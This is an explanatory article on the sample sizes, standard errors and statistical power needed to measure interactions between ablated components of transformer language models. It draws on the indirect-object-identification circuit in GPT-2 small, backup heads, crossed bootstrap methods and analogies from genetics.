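# Sample size and statistical power for measuring interactions between neural network components

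## What an interaction between components is

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). One run from prompt to logits is a forward pass. Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which hold thousands of neurons and work on one position at a time. Each head and block adds its output to a running sum that all later heads and blocks read.

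Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these parts do. In their basic experiment, they switch a part off, run the model again and measure how much worse it does. A component is anything they can switch off separately, whether a single neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a hundred heads treated as one unit. To switch off, or ablate, a component, they replace its output with something that carries no information about the current prompt. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). They then calculate a number, the metric Y, from the model's output.

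Much of the evidence on interactions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subnetwork of 26 of the model's 144 heads. They used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant.

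### Effects and interactions

Write Y(∅) for the metric with nothing ablated and Y(R) for the metric with the set of components R ablated. The effect of R is the drop:

Δ(R) = Y(∅) − Y(R)

A positive effect means that the model does the task better with R in place. Some effects are negative, because some heads work against the right answer. The interaction between two components A and B is whatever their joint effect leaves over after subtracting the two single effects:

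I(A,B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Substituting the definition of Δ gives the same thing in terms of the metric, I(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(∅), so an interaction takes four forward passes per prompt. The terms also regroup into

I(A,B) = [Y(A) − Y(A and B)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)]

where the first bracket is B's effect in a model that has already lost A and the second is B's effect in the intact model. An interaction is therefore a difference of differences. It measures how much B's importance changes when A goes, and by symmetry how much A's changes when B goes.

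*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from another GPT-2 small task, in which the prompt names the year an event began and the model has to complete the year it ended. Ablating the block MLP1 lowers the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, and the interaction is the difference, +0.216. Ablating MLP2 therefore lowers the metric by 0.517 in the intact model but by 0.733 when MLP1 is already ablated.

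Components of a transformer can interact because its layers pass the running sum of their contributions through nonlinear functions. If the output were just a sum of separate contributions, every interaction would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model vanishes when everything downstream responds linearly to both, and grows with the curvature of that response and with how far the ablation moves both. The interaction therefore depends on the ablation method. For MLP2 and MLP3 on the same task, mean ablation gives an interaction of +0.134 and resample ablation gives +0.087, a gap well beyond the sampling error of either figure.

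### A worked example: 26 heads against 118

The definitions also apply when A and B are large groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts and split the model's heads into two groups, the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it. They ablated each head by replacing its output with the output it produced on a prompt with the same template but different names. The table gives the average drop in logit difference under each of the four conditions.

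| | 118 other heads intact | 118 other heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| 26 circuit heads ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is 3.68, so the interaction is about −2.5 (the paper gives −2.52, calculated before rounding). Ablating every head therefore does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, which lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so these heads help in the first case and favour the wrong name in the second.

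Part of this follows from the model's starting logit difference, which is roughly 3.6. Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all 144 heads' outputs come from another prompt, the last position has no access to the two names and the logit difference should be near zero. The joint drop is then close to the full starting value. The circuit's drop of 4.75 is larger than the starting value, so the model does worse than guessing when it relies on the other 118 heads.

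### What the sign means

A positive interaction means that ablating two components together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, so each matters more once the other is gone. This happens when the components can substitute for each other. A negative interaction means that joint ablation does less damage than the sum, so each component matters less without the other. This happens when components work in sequence, because the later one has nothing to pass on once the earlier one is ablated. In the IOI circuit, for example, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, and a later group, the S-Inhibition heads, uses that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured negative interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head upstream of it, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

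Inferring a mechanism from the sign of an interaction is much less reliable than the reverse. For example, the 26-versus-118 interaction is strongly negative, but nobody would describe those two groups as consecutive links.

Papers differ on which sign of an interaction they call synergy or redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models trained on medical text, uses the formula above under the name "synergy" and reads negative values as redundancy, reasoning that overlapping parts fall short of the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead read the positive value for MLP1 and MLP2 as overlap, reasoning that parts with the same function can cover for each other. Both readings are reasonable. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits each pair's interaction into a synergy part and a redundancy part. Among ten IOI heads, it finds the strongest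 synergy between the induction heads (which belong to the upstream half of the chain above) and the S-Inhibition heads, although every such pair has a negative interaction in the convention used here.

The sign of an interaction also depends on whether the formula measures what two components add when present or, like the formula above, what is lost when they are missing. The two versions give the same number with opposite signs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses both, one for pairs of components and one for a single head and everything that bypasses it, so backup behaviour has a positive sign in one part of the paper and often a negative sign in another. Readers therefore need to check the formula before interpreting the sign.

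Dividing the interaction by the sum of the single effects gives a percentage, but a small interaction can produce a large ratio when that sum is also small. The largest ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, +0.678, comes from an interaction of only +0.122 divided by a sum of 0.180. The paper calls the ratio unstable and bases its one firm observation, an interaction of −1.806 in one model, on the raw difference.

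### Why single ablations miss backup heads

Researchers became interested in interactions because of a surprising result in the IOI circuit. Three heads in this circuit, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched the ablated model for heads that were compensating and found eight, which they called backup name movers. Most of these backup heads look unimportant when ablated one at a time in the intact model. The main heads also look unimportant when ablated, because the backup heads compensate for their loss.

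*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with zero ablation, starting from a logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore +0.72, which is larger than their separate effects combined. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model. Telling them apart requires an experiment that removes the main heads.

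The eight "backup" heads don't all behave as their name suggests. In the data of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the effect of head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10) rises from +0.05 to +0.31 when the name movers are removed, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it hurts the intact model but helps once the name movers are gone. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely change, with interactions of at most 0.02 in size. The eight heads' interactions with the name movers sum to about 1.06, of which heads 10.2 and 11.2 contribute 0.86.

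It is also an open question whether backups "switch on". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that they don't. They reduced an upstream signal in steps instead of removing it, and measured the contribution of downstream parts at each step. If a part switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They mostly found a straight line, with the downstream part already opposing the signal in the intact model and its opposition shrinking in proportion as the signal weakened. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal in this way. Both explanations predict a positive interaction, so distinguishing them takes a different experiment, such as theirs.

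### Interactions among three or more components

The order of an interaction, k, is the number of components in it. A single effect has order 1 and a pair has order 2. For three components, one starts from the joint effect, subtracts the three pair effects and adds the three single effects back:

I(A,B,C) = Δ(A,B,C) − Δ(A,B) − Δ(A,C) − Δ(B,C) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

This is the amount by which the interaction between A and B changes once C is gone, so the definition repeats the step that led from effects to pairs. For a set T of k components the general form is

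I(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |R|) Δ(R), summed over all subsets R of T

where |R| is the number of components in R. The full set gets a plus sign, subsets one smaller get a minus, subsets two smaller a plus, and so on down to the empty set, whose effect is zero by definition but whose forward pass is still necessary because every Δ uses it. A set of k components has 2^k subsets, so order 3 takes eight forward passes per prompt and order 5 takes 32. Each extra pass can add noise as well as cost.

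Vaidyanathan et al. and Gong et al. both prove that the interactions of every order within a set, including single effects, sum exactly to the set's joint effect. For three components, the three single effects, three pair interactions and one triple interaction sum to Δ(A,B,C).

Components can have a high-order interaction even when all their lower-order interactions are 0. For example, suppose a model has three identical components, any one of which is enough for it to do its task, and the metric is 3 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Ablating one or two of the components has no effect, so all three pair interactions are 0. Ablating all three lowers the metric by 3, so the order-3 interaction is 3, which a search through pairs would miss.

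### Which average is the target

"The interaction between A and B" can refer to quantities that call for different data.

On one prompt, with the ablation fixed, the interaction is a combination of four numbers. Repeating the same passes gives the same answer, apart from hardware rounding, so there is no sampling error and no confidence interval is needed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this point for single effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, writing that a researcher can compute a component's effect on one input exactly.

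Most published claims are about a behaviour in general, so the target is the average interaction over a population of prompts, which the researcher can only sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as draws from a larger unseen population. Méloux and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits and find that researchers seldom report any uncertainty. Results can differ between prompts. In the 26-versus-118 experiment, ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, but not on the other 140. Researchers also need to describe the population. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, and an average over those may not hold for names in ordinary prose.

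A third target is the interaction averaged over contexts, where a context is the set of other components already ablated when the researcher measures the interaction. Everything above used the empty context, with the rest of the model intact. In the imaginary model with three identical components, the interaction between A and B is 0 in that context and 3 in the context where C is missing. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the 142 other heads give 2^142 contexts, or about 5.6 × 10^42. That is too many to measure, so a researcher has to sample contexts and decide how much weight to give each one. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are two standard choices of weights. The estimate needs both enough prompts and enough contexts, because adding more of one doesn't reduce the error from having too few of the other.

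### Standard error, confidence interval, significance and power

The average interaction over prompts depends on which prompts are sampled, and its standard error measures how much it typically varies between samples. For n independently drawn prompts, this is the standard deviation of the per-prompt interactions (their typical spread around the mean) divided by √n, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error.

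Suppose the per-prompt interactions have a standard deviation of 1.3, which is about what the published figures imply for the 26-versus-118 example, and the sample has 169 prompts. The standard error is 1.3/13 = 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so for an estimated interaction of 0.30 it runs from about 0.10 to 0.50. The 95% refers to the procedure. If many researchers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population average. A review of empirical studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of readers overstate how certain they can be that a given interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a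 guide to such misreadings.

A significance test checks whether the data are compatible with an interaction of zero. Its significance level, usually 5%, is the false alarm rate the researcher accepts when the true value is zero. With a standard error of 0.10, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 0.196 from zero. A significant interaction can still be small. The weakest of the 36 chain pairs above, at −0.004, also has an interval that excludes zero, but is about a thousandth of the model's logit difference.

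Power is the probability that the test detects an interaction of a stated size. With the same 169 prompts, power is 80% for a true interaction of 0.28, about 50% for 0.20, and 17% for 0.10. At 17% power, about five out of six studies would miss the interaction, so a researcher who finds "no significant interaction" between two heads has learned very little about them. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for the statistics of model evaluations, cites earlier work showing that many standard language-processing test sets are too small for the effects that papers claim.

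## Finding where the noise comes from

Repeated runs on one prompt differ only by rounding, which matters for very small interactions. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart, so a change of 0.004 in a logit of that size is lost on a single prompt. For larger interactions, nearly all the noise comes from random sampling by the researcher or the model.

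### What is random

The main source of noise is the choice of prompts. Resample ablation adds more because it replaces an activation with one from a donor prompt, and a different donor would give a somewhat different effect. Metrics that depend on text the model writes, such as whether its answer is correct, also vary from run to run if the model samples its tokens. Metrics calculated directly from the logits don't have this sampling noise. Studies that average an interaction over contexts also draw random masks, which specify the components to ablate in each forward pass.

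More prompts reduce some of this noise but not all of it. Suppose the researcher draws m new donors for each of n independent prompts. The variance of the average interaction (the square of its standard error) is then

(σ²_prompt + σ²_donor / m) / n

where σ²_prompt is the variance between prompts and σ²_donor is the variance between donors on one prompt. If both are 1, then 100 prompts with one donor each give a standard error of 0.14. Using ten donors per prompt lowers it to 0.10. Using 1,000 prompts with one donor each lowers it to 0.045 and takes only about 30% more forward passes than the ten-donor design, so new prompts are usually the better purchase.

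If every prompt uses the same donor, adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of the interaction for that donor but doesn't reduce the error from using only one donor. Mean ablation has a milder form of this problem because the researcher estimates the average activation from a finite reference set and reuses it for every prompt.

| What varies | Do more prompts reduce the noise? | What else reduces it |
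|---|---|---|
| Names and other words inserted in a template | Yes | – |
| Templates | Only if the new prompts use new templates | – |
| Replacement activation, new for each prompt | Yes | Several donors per prompt |
| Replacement activation or average, shared by all prompts | No | More donors or a larger reference set |
| Text sampled from the model | Yes | Several samples per prompt |
| Masks, shared by all prompts | No | More masks |

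### How much effects vary between prompts

Some of the most direct evidence on variation between prompts concerns single effects. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The model has 32,491 edges, each connecting one component's output to a later component's input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean.

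It is not entirely clear which task the "about half" figure describes. The text on the experiment mentions only IOI, but the caption of the accompanying graph names Greater-Than, the year-completion task from the previous section. A separate graph covers IOI, and the limitations section lists both tasks. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough value for one small model on two simple tasks.

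An average can be estimated fairly precisely despite this variability, which Méloux and colleagues call high. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean and a 95% confidence interval of about ±10% of the mean. The 26-versus-118 interaction has a similar ratio, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 and a mean of about −2.5. But that interaction is unusually large, and an interaction of 0.1 with the same spread between prompts would have a standard deviation 13 times its mean.

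Exact measurement takes separate forward passes for every edge, so researchers often use a gradient approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates the effects of all edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the metric. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded the mean, which they attribute to noise from the approximation. However, they also report that EAP scores generally had both a lower standard deviation and a lower mean than the exact effects. The ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean fell proportionally more. EAP's error is also the same each time on a given prompt, unlike the random variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Adding prompts therefore brings the average closer to the average EAP score over all prompts, which can differ from the average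 exact effect.

They then tested how stable whole circuits are. They made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They searched for a circuit in each resample and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size corresponds to sharing about 72% of their edges.

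The 0.561 is an average over three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement). Results for individual combinations range from 0.33 to 1.00, with 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. The perfect score is for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where most variants of the search return a circuit with a single edge.

Overlap can be low even when the edges' effects are measured well, because the search has to keep or drop each edge, and a tiny change in scores can swap one edge near the cutoff for another. Circuits from newly generated datasets also overlapped more (0.790) than circuits from bootstrap resamples (0.561), which is odd because a bootstrap resample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment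 but on only 15% with new datasets. The two experiments therefore probably differ in something besides the sampling, so 0.561 is a poor guide to sampling noise alone.

### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish resampling variance, rephrasing variance and sample-wise variance.

Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. To measure it, researchers in one study drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. EAP-IG, a common scoring method, averages gradients at evenly spaced steps between two inputs. The study's alternative weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, so some of the instability comes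 from the scoring method rather than the prompts.

Rephrasing variance is how much a result changes when prompts pose the same task in different words. One study found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across templates. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, which seems to contradict this. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which may explain the difference because averaging can hide variation between individual prompts.

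Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, which is a strong claim to base on small models and simple tasks. But if templates can use different circuits, an interaction averaged over templates may combine quite different values, and adding prompts from the same templates won't show how the interaction behaves in other templates.

A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour well on average but seem to fail badly on some prompts, which is called sample-wise variance. The usual score, unfaithfulness, is the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, divided by the model's. In one set of prompts, most scores were low but one was as high as 20. Wu and colleagues found that such extremes came from dividing by the model's behaviour on prompts where it was close to zero. The undivided gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. Dividing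 each prompt's interaction by its single effects would cause the same problem. For a relative interaction, it is safer to average the interactions and the single effects over prompts before dividing.

### Calculating the standard error

Let D_i be the interaction on prompt i, calculated from the usual four forward passes. For example, suppose the logit difference is 3.5 with nothing ablated, 3.1 with A ablated, 3.0 with B ablated and 2.4 with both ablated. Then D_i = 3.1 + 3.0 − 2.4 − 3.5 = 0.2. The estimated interaction is the mean of the D_i, and for n independent prompts its standard error is the standard deviation of the D_i divided by √n, as before. Calculating the standard error from the D_i, rather than from the separate spreads of the four conditions, accounts for the tendency of the four measurements on a prompt to rise and fall together.

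Prompts in this field are rarely independent, because researchers usually generate them by filling names and objects into a few templates. The IOI dataset of Wu and colleagues has 14 templates, made from seven sentences with the two names in either order. Five of the seven begin with "Then" followed by the names. Prompts from one template differ in only a few words, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand unrelated sentences.

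The following table shows invented values of D_i for four templates and four pairs of names.

| | Names 1 | Names 2 | Names 3 | Names 4 | Template mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Template 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Template 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Template 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The overall mean is 0.6. Treating the 16 values as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.33 and a standard error of 0.08. But most of the variation is between templates, and there are only four templates. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a standard error of 0.37/√4 = 0.18. With 400 pairs of names instead of four, treating the values as independent would give a standard error of about 0.008, but the standard error based on the template means would still be 0.18.

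Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the general result for data with two crossed factors, meaning that levels of one factor occur in combination with levels of the other. If a researcher combines each of R templates with each of C name pairs, the variance of the mean is

σ²_template / R + σ²_name / C + σ²_rest / (R × C)

where σ²_rest is the variation that neither factor explains. Treating the prompts as independent amounts to dividing all three variances by R × C. The resulting error can be enormous in large datasets. In a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix, Owen calculates that it would understate the part of the variance due to customers by a factor of about 646 and the part due to films by about 56,200.

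### Resampling templates and names together

When one factor causes most of the dependence between prompts, it is enough to average the results for prompts that share the same value of that factor and treat those averages as the data. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, tested the effect of cutting certain attention connections on 847 pairs of prompts built from 66 cultural items, such as the Holi festival. They ran their t-tests on the 66 item averages instead of the 847 pairs. But their prompts also reuse 77 cultural identities, and averaging by item doesn't account for that.

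A crossed bootstrap handles both kinds of overlap. For templates and names it works as follows:

1. Draw R templates with replacement from the R available.
2. Draw C name pairs with replacement from the C available, and use the same draw for every template.
3. Copy each prompt according to how often its template and its names came up. A template drawn twice and a name pair drawn three times give six copies of their shared prompt. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains the same rule for experiments with participants and test items.
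4. Calculate the mean of D_i over the copies.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the means estimates the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% confidence interval.

Owen cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, and shows that this method slightly overestimates the variance when both factors have many levels. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, which is useful for prompts that also vary in place and object.

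With only a few templates, the crossed bootstrap can give too small a standard error. In the invented example it gives 0.16, whereas adding the variances from templates and names directly gives 0.19. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small when the spread is estimated from only four templates. The t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate, gives 3.18. The 95% interval is then about 0.6 ± 0.6, which almost reaches zero. Treating the 16 prompts as independent would have given 0.6 ± 0.16.

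### A group study of the IOI circuit

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a crossed bootstrap to study interactions between three groups of heads in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. The 1,024 prompts combined 128 pairs of names with four sentence frames, each in two name orders. The bootstrap resampled frames and name pairs but always kept both orders, because they are the only orders of interest and not a sample from a larger set.

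Under mean ablation, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and ablating the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If the effects were additive, ablating both groups would raise it by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, so the interaction is 1.830, with a 95% interval of 1.569 to 2.076. Ablating the negative name movers raises the logit difference by 2.270 in the intact model but by only 0.440 when the name movers are already ablated. Erramilli's explanation is that the negative heads suppress a name that other heads are already copying, so they have less to suppress without the name movers. The interaction is positive even though neither group is a backup for the other.

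Beyond the three pairwise interactions, the groups have an order-3 interaction of 0.319 (interval 0.215 to 0.439), which Erramilli calls a three-way residual.

Four frames are a small sample, so these intervals may be too narrow. If nearly all the uncertainty came from the frames, intervals based on the t distribution would be almost twice as wide, but both would still exclude zero.

A more serious limitation is that a bootstrap interval covers only the kinds of variation it resamples. Under zero ablation, Erramilli's interaction between the name movers and their backups is 1.268, with an interval of 1.013 to 1.558. Gong and colleagues, also using zero ablation, measured +0.72 between three name movers and eight backups, well below that interval. Both measurements could be correct for their own prompts, since resampling four frames tells us little about other kinds of frames.

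Another experiment in the preprint used a single template, 256 name pairs and 240 masks to test whether interactions help predict the effect of ablating subsets of the heads. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced the average prediction error by 0.1265 logits, with a bootstrap interval of 0.1195 to 0.1338. The interval is narrow partly because the bootstrap resampled only the prompts, so it doesn't include uncertainty about other templates or masks.

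### Changing the ablation method changes the quantity

Erramilli repeated the group study with zero ablation. The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers fell only slightly, from 1.830 to 1.681, but the order-3 interaction nearly doubled, from 0.319 to 0.601 (interval 0.417 to 0.790). The published figures also imply that ablating the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.304 under mean ablation but raises it by about 0.115 under zero ablation.

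These differences come from the ablation method, since the prompts were the same. Zero ablation removes a head's typical output, which mean ablation leaves in place, so the two methods measure different quantities. Each confidence interval reflects only the sampling error under one method, so more prompts would narrow the intervals without bringing the two values together. The mean-ablation interval for the name movers and negative name movers contains the zero-ablation value of 1.681, but only because the two values happen to be close. For the order-3 interaction, neither method's interval contains the other's value. Pooling the two sets of results would give an average that describes neither experiment.

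The strength of an intervention matters too. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the input tokens and found different circuits as they varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5. They describe raising the amplitude as changing the question from which components respond to small disturbances to which respond to large ones.

Researchers can still check whether a qualitative claim holds under several ablation methods. In Erramilli's study, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers was the largest of the three pairwise interactions for every combination of frame and name order, under both mean and zero ablation. This supports calling it the largest on these prompts, but researchers who report its size have to specify the ablation method.

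## Why each order is harder to estimate

Suppose a researcher runs every forward pass on a new randomly drawn prompt, so no two ablation conditions share prompts. Each pass then gives the average metric for its condition plus independent noise with variance σ². This design is wasteful, but it is the simplest one for showing why error grows with the order of an interaction.

### Independent noise

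An interaction of order k combines 2^k conditions, each with a plus or a minus sign. Writing out every Δ in the order-3 formula gives

I(A,B,C) = Y(∅) − Y(A) − Y(B) − Y(C) + Y(A,B) + Y(A,C) + Y(B,C) − Y(A,B,C)

When quantities are independent, their variances add, whether the quantities themselves are added or subtracted. With m passes per condition, each condition's average has variance σ²/m, so the estimated interaction has variance

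2^k σ²/m

Each extra component therefore doubles the variance and multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.41.

That comparison is too kind to high orders, because each extra component also doubles the number of conditions. If the researcher can afford N passes in total, each condition gets only m = N/2^k of them, and the variance becomes

2^k σ² × 2^k/N = 4^k σ²/N

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 2^k σ/√N, so it doubles with each order for a fixed N. Keeping it constant takes four times as many passes for each extra component, because there are twice as many conditions and each requires twice as many passes. The table shows the passes needed for a standard error of 0.05 when σ = 1.

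| Order | Conditions | Passes per condition | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,200 | 25,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,400 | 102,400 |

The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* derives the same result for orders 1 and 2, with standard errors of 2σ/√N and 4σ/√N. Both figures assume that the estimate uses all N measurements. In an experiment with the four conditions for a pair, the effect of A in the intact model uses only two of them, so its standard error is smaller than the interaction's by a factor of √2, not 2. (The post gives this last ratio the wrong way round.)

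### One context or an average over contexts

The same arithmetic applies to interactions between mutations, which geneticists call epistasis. *The context-dependence of mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2015) defines epistasis with the same signed sum and compares two versions of it. One measures each interaction in a single reference protein with no other mutations, which corresponds to ablating components in an otherwise intact model. The other averages the interaction over every combination of the remaining mutations.

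The journal version, *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, applies both of these to four mutations in a potassium channel, for which earlier researchers had measured all 16 combinations. The table shows the typical error at each order.

| Order | Error with a single reference | Error when averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The errors in the averaged interactions double with each order, consistent with their variance of 4^k σ²/N, because every averaged interaction uses all 16 measurements. With a single reference, an interaction of order k uses only 2^k of the 16, and the errors grow by roughly √2 per order. The two columns are equal at order 4, where there are no other mutations to average over.

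Averaging thus gives more precise estimates at low orders from the same data, but it measures a different quantity. In another protein from the same paper, one mutation changes the binding energy by +2.22 in the reference protein, by −1.54 when a particular second mutation is present, and by −0.41 on average over all four contexts. A researcher who wants to know what a head does in the intact model can't use the average, even if its error is small.

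### Running every condition on the same prompts

A paired design runs each prompt under all 2^k conditions. If the intact model does well on a prompt, it tends to do fairly well on that prompt after an ablation too, so the measurements are correlated. Suppose every condition has variance σ² across prompts and every pair of conditions has the same correlation r.

The metric on a given prompt then behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, with variance rσ², is common to all conditions. The other, with variance (1 − r)σ², is specific to each condition and independent of the rest. An interaction has as many plus signs as minus signs, so the common part cancels. Only the 2^k specific parts are left, and with m prompts the variance is

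2^k σ²(1 − r)/m

or 4^k σ²(1 − r)/N in terms of total passes. With r = 0.9, the totals in the first table fall to 160, 640, 2,560 and 10,240. Pairing makes every order ten times cheaper in this case, but a pair still costs four times as much as a single effect.

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU, contains a simulation that fits this formula. With 40 measurements on separate people, the power was about 35% for each of two main effects (the average effects of the two treatments) and for their interaction. Taking all four measurements from each person, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, raised the power to about 60% for all three. A correlation of 0.5 should halve the variance, which raises a test's power from 35% to about 60%.

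The tutorial also pairs only one of the two treatments, so that each person receives both levels of the first treatment but only one level of the second. The interaction then gains as much power as the effect of the first treatment, while the effect of the second lags behind. For ablations, this would mean running the intact model and the model without A on one set of prompts, and running the model without B and the model without both on another. The interaction can be written as

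I(A,B) = [Y(A) − Y(∅)] − [Y(A and B) − Y(B)]

and the common part cancels inside each bracket, because each bracket uses one set of prompts. The effect of B compares the two sets, so there the common part stays.

### When the correlations differ

If all correlations are equal, the interaction on a single prompt, D_i, has twice the variance of a single effect, whichever components the researcher picks. There is no reason to expect this ratio to hold for real components.

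Suppose the intact metric has variance 1 across prompts. Ablating A lowers it by an amount that varies between prompts with variance 0.1, ablating B lowers it by an independent amount with the same variance, and the two effects add up exactly on every prompt. Then D_i is 0 on every prompt, so its variance is also 0. The six correlations between the four conditions are nearly equal, ranging from 0.91 to 0.96. But putting their average, 0.94, into the formula gives D_i a variance of 0.26, more than twice that of either effect. The small differences between the correlations make the true variance zero, so a researcher can't safely replace the correlations with their average.

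Two heads that barely interact on any prompt therefore have little variance in D_i. One example is the weakest of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 36 chain pairs, with an interaction of −0.004. Its confidence interval excluded zero. If that interval came from 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of D_i was at most about 0.065, a twentieth of the standard deviation for the 26 heads against the 118.

In biology, each measurement has its own error, which can look like an interaction. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* analyses the growth of yeast strains with one or two genes deleted. The researchers simulated data in which no two deletions interacted, then added noise at the level of the original experiment. Interactions still appeared in the simulated data. According to the study's 2013 preprint, noise accounted for all the observed variation in interactions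 when one of the two deletions had no effect on growth. By contrast, ablating an attention head that does nothing gives an interaction of zero on every prompt, apart from rounding.

The equal-correlation formula can also underestimate how many prompts are needed to measure an interaction. If two components are perfect substitutes, the model loses the behaviour only when both are removed. Each single effect is then 0 on every prompt, so a few prompts are enough to measure it exactly. The interaction equals the full loss from removing both, which may vary widely between prompts.

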